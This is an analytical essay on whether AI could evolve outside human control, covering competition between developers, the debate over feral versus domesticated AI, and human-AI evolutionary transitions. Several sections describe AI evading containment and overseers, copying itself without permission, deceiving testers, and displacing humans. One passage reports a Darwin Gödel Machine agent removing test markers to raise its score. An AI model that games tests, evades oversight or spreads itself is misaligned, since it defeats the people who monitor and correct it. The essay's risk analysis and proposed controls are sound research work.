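People still decide which AI systems to copy. Researchers started and ended the populations of agents described above, and companies choose which models to release, update and retire. AI would evolve outside human control if systems spread without permission, passed on their differences, and succeeded or failed for reasons nobody had chosen. Researchers disagree about how near this is, and about whether competition between companies already has much the same effect.

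### Competition between developers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape AI much as it shapes living things. Companies copy the agents that do best against rivals and drop the others, so natural selection may come to matter more than the designers' intentions. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

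*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The word does not imply a motive. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems is selfish in this sense, even if everyone involved is pleased with its work.

Hendrycks illustrates the process with an imagined future in which companies give agents broad goals and a few restrictions. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it generally does better, and competitors copy it. Companies check their agents' decisions carefully at first, but after months without a visible mistake they stop, to save money. Eventually AIs develop their own successors, perhaps many generations in a few minutes, and the original designers' wishes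 have little influence.

Whether the less restricted agent does better depends on how often the authorities catch it and how customers react. Hendrycks allows for this, since his remedies include institutions that encourage cooperation. He has identified a real pressure on developers, but we can't tell from his argument how strong it is compared with the law, reputation and what buyers want.

Helpfulness can also evolve, for instance among relatives or through repeated interaction, but Hendrycks doubts that this will protect people from AIs that surpass them. Hamilton's rule gives his doubt some support, because selection could favour help between copies of one model, which share inherited instructions, but people carry none of those instructions.

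### Selection as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three requirements but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the requirements too. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry points out that breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them. Even breeds known for aggression are that way because breeders wanted them to be. In his terms, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

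By this standard, today's AI is domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so even ruthless market competition can favor docility. A model that threatens its users, for example, is unlikely to stay on sale.

Boudry and Friederich also argue, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, offspring inherit nearly everything from one or two parents, and adaptations build up through many small changes. AI developers borrow features from unrelated systems, replace whole designs at once, and can partly foresee what a change will do. A slight tendency to resist being switched off might help one version survive, but the next version may not inherit it if engineers start again from a different design.

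This is a good reason to doubt that today's companies are accidentally breeding selfish AI. But the argument from borrowing is weaker, because bacteria also borrow genes from unrelated lineages, which helps them evolve antibiotic resistance. Foresight is also less reassuring when an AI has it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that self-improving systems might make large, directed changes themselves, and those changes would serve whatever goals the systems had.

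They therefore disagree with Hendrycks mainly about markets. They agree with him that superintelligent AIs reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The evolving part could be a prompt, a small file that adjusts a model, or the procedure that trains it. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a version succeeds if people or programs reuse, adapt or deploy it more often than its rivals.

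The three researchers distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Programmers have done this for decades. AutoML-Zero, for example, combined simple mathematical operations to evolve short programs that rediscovered basic ideas of machine learning. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on an open environment, where variants spread if they hold on to resources or avoid removal, whether or not anyone wants them.

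The researchers use Tierra as a small-scale example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved in it, followed by hosts that resisted them and then programs that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them. The researchers conclude that selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem where things multiply with inherited variation. The digital cells in DISHTINY did evolve to share resources, but mainly within their own group, so cooperation among AIs would not necessarily include people.

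AI would not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms by releasing oxygen, without deliberately competing with them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers think that because AI and people depend on some of the same resources, an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need. For this reason, they think the ability to keep evolving may be a more important milestone than human-level intelligence.

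### Why AI could evolve quickly

An AI system can pass on what it learns during use if the lesson goes into its notes, instructions or weights, whereas a living thing usually has to wait for a useful mutation. Developers already store some learned changes in adapters, which are small sets of weights they can attach to a larger model. They also merge models by combining their weights, so an improvement made in one lineage can move to another.

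Suppose a program needs three changes, each of which turns up about once in a thousand attempts. Finding all three at once would take about a billion attempts. If separate lineages can each find one change and share it, a few thousand attempts may be enough, provided the changes work together when combined.

Language models might go further by working out which ability they lack and finding existing code that supplies it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to a cancer that takes over developmental programs already present in the body's genome. Models can also pass traits on through training data, so a trait could spread without anyone copying the model that first had it. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model that liked owls produced data made up only of numbers, and another model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too.

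Extra search brings diminishing returns. In Lo and Zhao's model, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but even in the most favourable case the gain grows only as 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 therefore adds no more than going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that even the breeder scenario is risky. Farmers have bred cattle for more milk and plants for larger fruit, traits that don't help the organism escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive the people overseeing it or get around their restrictions.

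Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for greater ability without making them harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he also rejects the common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost every goal. He thinks this argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

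The chess example shows that a system can be skilled at a task without wanting to escape. It is weaker evidence about whether a system could escape, because chess programs can't write software or persuade people. A system may also get around its controls without a general desire for power. For example, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its test markers because this raised its score.

Lo and Zhao show how a breeder's mistake could grow. If a test rewards the wrong behaviour, more search brings the population to that behaviour sooner, even as its scores rise. For example, a lineage might grow fastest when it splits 70 to 30 between two actions, while a faulty test rewards a split of 90 to 10. A more thorough search would then make the lineage start shrinking sooner. Natural selection might eventually correct the error, but only after real losses.

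Testing can also miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, say that developers will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning their behavior in tests. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, on average, has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If its copies then carry out a million tasks a day, about ten will fail catastrophically each day.

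In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the point about testing but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. But one dangerous dog can harm only those near it, whereas every copy of a model may have the same rare fault.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks that language models only imitate the deception in their training text, since deceiving someone doesn't help a deployed model leave more copies. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive. Retraining selects against the deception that companies notice, but it could leave behind the kinds that tests don't detect. Neither side cites evidence that deceptive versions get copied more often, which is what matters for evolution.

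### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume someone is in charge of copying. They think selection among AI models resembles ecology more than farming. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and share them. A company may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for versions that keep people's attention, and attackers for versions that help them break into computers.

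Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds through many individual decisions, without a central plan. He thinks that because people want different things, AIs are less likely to all become selfish in the same way. If criminals breed harmful systems, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive. He makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents became parents.

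He is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind. But he also says many of those historical breeders selected unconsciously, which makes the boundary less clear. Suppose people keep returning to chatbots that make them feel needed, and developers copy the most popular ones. Dependence on chatbots could then increase even though no user or developer wanted it. People would still control the copying, so the system would not be feral, but they would not have chosen the trait that spread.

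### Containment and resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving system selects for the ability to evade containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, for example, that each program in a population leaves four copies a week. Defenders delete 90% of the copies of ordinary programs before they can multiply, but only half the copies of a rare variant. Each week, the ordinary population shrinks to 40% of its previous size, while the variant population doubles.

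If there are 10,000 ordinary programs and one resistant variant at the start, the population falls to about 105 in six weeks. By then 64 of the programs are resistant, although the fall in the total makes the defence seem to be working. After 12 weeks there are more than 4,000 programs, nearly all of them resistant.

This also shows that containment doesn't have to be perfect. If defenders could delete more than three-quarters of each variant's copies, every variant would die out. People eradicated smallpox without preventing every infection, although Boudry notes that it is the only infectious human disease they have eradicated. The difficulty is keeping deletion above that threshold for variants that have not appeared yet.

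Limiting new escapes is as important as removing escaped copies, because removal may not be enough if copies keep escaping. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that unauthorised copies can accumulate even when each lineage of them dies out. For example, suppose that one authorised copy in a thousand gives rise to an unauthorised copy each generation, and that monitoring limits unauthorised copies to an average of half a successor each. If there are always 1,000 authorised copies, the number of unauthorised ones settles at about two. If the authorised population starts at 1,000 and doubles every generation, there are almost 700 unauthorised copies after ten generations, and the number is still rising.

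Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He thinks the likely result is an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. Defenders would use obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely kill off their hosts, and that a rogue system could win permanently only if it improved faster than anyone could respond.

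The record of malware is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about software that evolves than Boudry suggests. He and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they multiply without mutation. Some do alter their own code, but people have written most new malware, so defenders have mainly faced human opponents. The comparison with parasites also holds only while feral AIs depend on people, as they would at first because people run the power stations and data centres. A system that could maintain its own machines would be more like a competitor than a parasite, and Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove several large mammals to extinction. He replies that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people, but this helps only if the domesticated ones are about as capable and remain under control.

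### What is already in place

The table compares the two sides' views on each condition with the evidence.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without permission | AI systems have done it in tests | Could lead to uncontrolled evolution | Likely to happen outside tests someday |
| Heredity | Copies can keep weights, code, instructions and notes | Learned improvements can be inherited too | Sharing between lineages makes evolution less Darwinian |
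| Variation | People adapt and merge models, and some agents edit their own code | Directed changes make evolution faster | Directed changes make evolution less Darwinian |
| Resources | Agents can use computers and online services, but people maintain the machines | AI will compete with people for resources | Domesticated AIs can hold feral ones back |
| Who selects | Mostly developers and users | Many selectors amount to an ecology | Many selectors are still breeders |

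Heredity and variation are the least doubtful requirements for evolution. Copying without permission has become easier to demonstrate. The April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, whereas the July reply cites tests in which systems copied themselves, including one published after the April paper. These findings are compatible, because a program can copy itself to another machine without being able to keep that machine running or pay for it. The April paper lists self-maintenance and open-ended Darwinian evolution as unmet thresholds, and developers' deployment rules still limit such evolution.

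The evidence is weakest for selection without people. Cadotte notes that proving autonomous evolution would require showing that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. A hundred escaped copies of one model would not show this if they were all identical, or if some survived only because their computers stayed switched on. Researchers would need to follow several variants over generations in similar conditions and find that the same ones kept doing better.

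Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check whether a system has all the parts of an evolutionary loop: whether it can create new instances, whether changes persist in the copies, how variation arises, what determines success, and how much access the system has to the outside world. This is more useful than asking only how capable a model is, because the ability to evolve depends on these properties, and even a modest model could have all five. To show why such checks are becoming urgent, they cite an agent that revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. The agent could vary and keep its changes, but the example involved only a single agent, not a population.

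### A new individual or a replacement

Szathmáry warns that people may witness a new major transition in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement alone would not be a transition in individuality, because the surviving population can go on reproducing separately, as it did before. Cyanobacteria transformed life on Earth without joining the organisms they displaced, and AI could be just as destructive without forming a larger unit.

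Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "evolve" in a wider sense. They argue that adapters and merging have changed how AI systems store and pass on information, and that teams of agents are beginning to function as larger units. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new higher-level unit of selection. Adapters may be an example of the first kind, but teams of agents are not yet an example of the second, because no team has been shown to produce new teams that inherit its features without people copying them.

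In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks makes a related objection. He does not think current trends show a major transition, because growing complexity and new ways of handling information also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He would count the appearance of an entirely new realm of intelligent life as a major transition, but under the narrower definition that alone would not be enough.

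Uncontrolled evolution could still lead to a transition in individuality. Copies of one model are as closely related as the cells of a body, and groups of them would compete without experimenters having to arrange it. Groups that protected their members and spread together might then do better than single programs. But Tierra also had identical copies and unsupervised competition, and it produced parasites before its evolution levelled off. AIs might both unite and then displace people, but preventing them from uniting would not necessarily prevent them from displacing people.

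### Keeping reproduction under human control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend central human control over AI reproduction, which they say must be "absolute and complete". They would require human approval before a system could deploy or host itself. They would also treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, with records of where they came from. They also want licensing, staged releases and routine tests for deception.

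Rana and Singh turn some of this into auditable rules. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke. The lineage records would also help researchers gather the missing evidence on whether particular inherited changes spread.

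Another option is isolation. In The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), Steven Novella supports running evolutionary systems in a sealed environment and releasing the results only after thorough testing, but he wonders whether a deceptive system could behave well until its release. Even if a sandbox stops a program from copying itself during a test, the testers could still wrongly decide to release it.

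Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that this principle often ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The case for this ban is strong even if his criticism is right, because people can get most of the benefits of AI without software that spreads by itself. Requiring a licence for every adapter would be harder to justify, since many are small changes that pose little risk.

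Open-weight models are the hardest to control centrally. A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. People can also copy or merge those weights privately without recording it in a registry. No one can therefore fully control how these models reproduce, though this doesn't mean that they are evolving by themselves, because people still do most of the copying.

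For models that are already public, controlling where they run is more realistic. Large computing providers could refuse unsigned agents, require a responsible person for each account, and stop programs that start new copies without approval. Private computers would remain outside this system, so some unauthorised copies might survive. Developers can also limit the problem before release by testing whether a model can copy itself and withholding the weights if it can. The release decision matters more for open-weight models, because developers cannot reverse it if they later find something the first test missed.

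## Humans and AI as parts of one evolving unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, who worked on the bacterial mat experiments, has argued since 2023 that people and AI might unite instead of competing, so that natural selection would act on the two together.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether groups of people could become something like beehives, which would be a fraternal transition. The paper describes this as very unlikely because human societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them. A state could try to force the change by assigning people to groups, forbidding them to have children outside their group, and splitting every group that met some target. But members would still differ genetically, so new groups might not resemble the old ones, and individuals would gain by breaking any rule that disadvantaged them.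 The arrangement would last only as long as the state enforced it.

An egalitarian transition between people and AI devices would need less. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry a device whose software learns from its owner, and requires parents to copy the contents to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' software as well as their genes. If some combinations of person and software led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination. The law would be an ecological scaffold, like the mats' glass vials.

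Rainey illustrates the idea with an experiment on red and green bacteria that were identical except for a fluorescent protein. The experimenters grew mixed communities in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells each time. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells took over. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both colours were still there after 35 rounds. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, but only because the experimenters kept choosing. Computer models, but not the experiment itself, showed partners going on to evolve interactions that kept the mix steady without outside help.

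Rainey singles out AI from other tools that people depend on and whose designs they pass on, such as hammers, because it learns from its owner and responds immediately, so the two can adapt quickly to each other. He also worries that this responsiveness could let a government or religious group steer families' behaviour by altering the software they pass on.

### Components that a lineage makes for itself

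People built AI, whereas the ancestor of the mitochondrion was a free-living microbe before it joined another cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces a new component from within and parents then pass it to their offspring, creating a new kind of individual.

Most things that lineages produce never reach this stage. A duplicated gene may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Nearly every child acquires a language, but languages persist only because people do. An earlier draft of the paper also discusses peroxisomes, small compartments that cells build from their own proteins and pass on when they divide. Complex cells came to rely on peroxisomes, which have no DNA and no evolutionary interests of their own. Contagious tumours do have their own evolutionary interests, but they harm the animals they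 infect.

The bacterial mats are the best precedent because their reproductive cells first arose as cheats within the mats. But those cells could already divide, while AI systems still mostly rely on people to copy them.

Rainey's claims have become more cautious. In 2023 he called transitions between humans and AI devices "imminently realizable". According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his latest paper describes three routes to a transition and sets out how biologists could recognise one, but does not predict that one will happen.

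| Route | What reproduces | What passes to offspring | Does the composite meet Lewontin's requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Humans only | Human genes and customs | No, because the composite has no offspring |
| Reproducing AI lineages | Humans and AI, separately | Genes on one side, code or weights on the other | Only if the same lineages stay together over generations |
| AI passed from parents to children | Humans, with a copy of the AI for each child | Genes and the parents' AI | Yes, if the AI stays distinctive and affects how many children people have |

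### AI that persists without reproducing

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into one individual. They describe a worldwide AI that learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do, without copying itself. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists partner choice, careers and access to education among the things AI already influences.

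Such an AI could change which people have more children. Dairy farming did this too, by favouring adults who could digest milk, but farmers and cows did not become one individual. A dating service that matched half of all couples would affect the next generation, but the service and its users would not reproduce together as a unit, creating a new service with its own users. Developers can retrain the service and keep the improvements, but this changes one continuing system.

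A single worldwide AI would also have no rivals, so selection would have nothing to act on. Bownds (2025), in a blog post also called *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes the argument to be that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. That would supply variation, and the sturdier combinations would last longer. But if the survivors leave no offspring, this process only removes combinations and can't build up improvements over generations.

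Rainey allows for a borderline case in which people can have children only while using a particular AI system. If the children had to use the same system, its users would form a lineage tied to it, and some of these lineages might grow faster than others. Even then, a system that grew from ten million to twenty million users would be one larger composite, not two. Rainey concludes that persistent AI remains largely outside full Darwinian individuality, a weaker claim than he and Hochberg made a year earlier.

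### AI that reproduces

On the second route, AI lineages that already copy themselves with inherited variation, as evolvable AI would, enter partnerships with people. An AI lineage might then spread because its users prosper. But two populations that help each other are not yet one individual. If people can switch AIs whenever they like, a person in a successful pair may have children who use an unrelated system, and the combination is lost.

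The AI could also spread to strangers whether or not its user had children, so it would depend less on any one family than *Buchnera* bacteria depend on their aphid. Rainey expects that human and AI partners would need ways to police, punish or choose each other. He adds that it may be hard to say what counts as reproduction when people also design the AI.

The third route, in which children receive their parents' AI, is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Parents already pass phones, applications and subscriptions on to their children, but nobody has shown that inherited differences between families' phones affect how many children people have.

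Rainey suggests that only one parent should supply a child's software, just as only mothers supply mitochondria. If both parents supplied it, rival versions could compete inside the child's device and harm the child. But if only mothers passed on software, a version that helped daughters while harming sons could spread, because sons would not pass on their copies.

### Businesses that found new businesses

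Companies vary and compete, but they rarely have offspring. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI could lower that cost. In Rainey's example, a business stores its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. A copy of the system goes to a new place, recruits people and trains them in the same routines. The new business resembles its parent, and if it does well, it can found others.

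Neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt offers data on such businesses. To show selection among them, researchers would need to record which business descended from which, how the businesses differed, how many new ones each founded, and how closely descendants resembled their parents. Breeders combine these quantities in the equation

*R* = *h*²*S*.

Here *S* is the difference between the parents' average for some trait, counting each parent once per descendant, and the average for all businesses. The heritability *h*² is the share of this difference that descendants inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in one generation.

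Suppose the trait is the share of decisions that the AI makes without asking staff. Half the businesses are at 80% and half at 40%, so the average is 60%. If each business at 80% founds three descendants and each business at 40% founds one, the parents' average weighted by number of descendants is 70%, so *S* is 10 percentage points. The next generation would average 70% with perfect inheritance and 65% with a heritability of one half. With a heritability of zero, it would stay at 60% no matter how much the parents differed in number of descendants.

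Descendants may also resemble their parents for reasons unrelated to the AI. A rich parent can give each new business more money, and businesses in one city share customers. Researchers would therefore have to start copies of several AI systems in comparable markets with equal funding, and check whether the same systems kept leaving more descendants. They would also have to measure reproduction by counting new businesses, not revenue or new branches under the same head office, which only show that a company has grown.

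Even a positive result would not show that people had become part of the new individual. The descendant business inherits its AI system but hires its staff locally. Rainey expects such businesses to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. This affects who works there, but the employees still have their children outside the business, and those children can work elsewhere. The evolving unit might then be the AI system and its routines, with each new business recruiting its own staff, much as young squid collect their glowing bacteria from the sea.

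### Which partner ends up in command

The complex cell formed from two microbes that ended up with very different roles. One was an archaeon, a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria, and its descendants gave rise to the nucleus. The other was a bacterium that became the mitochondrion. *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation* reports that human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins because many of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the host's genome.

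Rainey infers that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in control. Selection on the combined unit would favour whichever part coordinated it best, regardless of which made the other. People could therefore create AI and still become like the mitochondria in a cell, essential but subordinate. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) gives humans and AI the same roles.

The logic is sound, but the complex cell is a poor precedent for the original partner losing control. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* presents evidence that many of the gene duplications behind the complex cell's features occurred in the archaeal line before the mitochondrion's ancestor split from its closest known relatives. If so, the archaeon was already becoming more complex and supplied the nucleus, while the later arrival became the mitochondrion. Humans would then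 correspond to the archaeon. Rao notes that biologists still disagree about the order of events, so we can't tell from this history which partner AI would resemble.

The roles of people and mitochondria don't match exactly either. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Mitochondria also provide energy, but the nucleus holds most of the cell's genes. People who still carried the genes and raised the children would keep part of the nucleus's role. They would lose much of the advantage this gives them if AI came to decide who had children with whom, so AI's influence on partner choice matters more here than its influence on the music they hear.

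Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a transformation would be neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable organisation. However, stability benefits the whole and may not reassure parts that value their autonomy. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey want people to steer the process to preserve human agency.

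### Slow families and fast software

Selection on families would be very slow. Suppose that one family in a hundred has a combination of genes and software that leads to 5% more children, and that the children always inherit it. The combination would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years at 25 years a generation, to reach half of all families. If developers replaced the software every two years, it would go through over a thousand versions in that time. Even a combination that doubled the number of children would take about 165 years.

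Two partners can evolve as a unit even if one reproduces much faster than the other. *Buchnera* bacteria divide much faster than aphids breed, but they reach new aphids only when their host has young. Software, by contrast, can reach millions of unrelated households in a day, and each update makes families' devices more alike. Suppose parents copy their software when a child is born, and every year an update replaces a tenth of what makes it distinctive with material that all users share. After 25 years, only 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the distinctive material is left to pass on to the next generation. A law could ban the updates, but families would then have software that was decades out of date and good reason to break the law.

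Growing dependence on AI does not solve this problem. Someone who can't work without AI may still be able to switch systems, so even strong dependence on AI can fall short of West and colleagues' test, which human societies also fail. People also depend on electricity without forming an individual with the power grid. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI composite with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

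### The older idea of a global brain

Long before modern AI, writers imagined humanity as part of a larger being. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces this idea through several traditions. In the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism but thought it had no separate organ of thought. In the 1930s, Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells imagined worldwide stores of knowledge that anyone could consult. Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Heylighen uses it for the network of people, computers and shared knowledge, which no person or machine controls.

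In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) argues that global society is a living system. He defines a living system as one that produces its own parts, so a childless aunt is alive but a computer virus is not, even though it can copy itself. In a society, people and their artefacts together produce more people and artefacts. Countries and companies rely on people and goods from elsewhere, so Heylighen thinks only global society fully qualifies as a living system.

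This system fails Rainey's requirements for the same reason that a single worldwide AI does. There is only one global society, and it has no rivals and no parent to resemble. Heylighen suggests that colonies on other planets might one day be its offspring, but until then selection cannot act on it.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes the global brain as a metasystem transition. It could still be one without reproducing, because Turchin's definition requires a mechanism of control but not reproduction. Heylighen uses Powers's theory of control to propose the market as that mechanism, although Powers himself concluded that societies have no control systems. When a product runs short, its price rises and producers make more, so markets can correct particular shortages, but this does not show that they keep society as a whole near any goal. Rainey and Hochberg's AI would be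 a better candidate for a controller if it monitored people's behaviour and acted to keep that behaviour near a target. However, such a controller would be harder to reconcile with Heylighen's expectation that his superorganism will bring more freedom and less hierarchy.

Heylighen also criticises earlier writers for failing to explain how a new level would emerge. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that the world would soon have around ten billion people, about the number of neurons they thought a brain had. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy. Rainey's account is more useful because it specifies what would have to reproduce and what offspring would have to inherit.

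Researchers are still interested in the broader idea of a merger. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group, partly funded by Google, that met in September 2026 to discuss whether humans and AI might combine as microbes once did. James Evans, one of its organisers, spoke of AI that "in some sense becomes part of us". Language has already become part of us without creating a new evolutionary individual, so a closer bond with AI would not create one unless the combination also began to reproduce.
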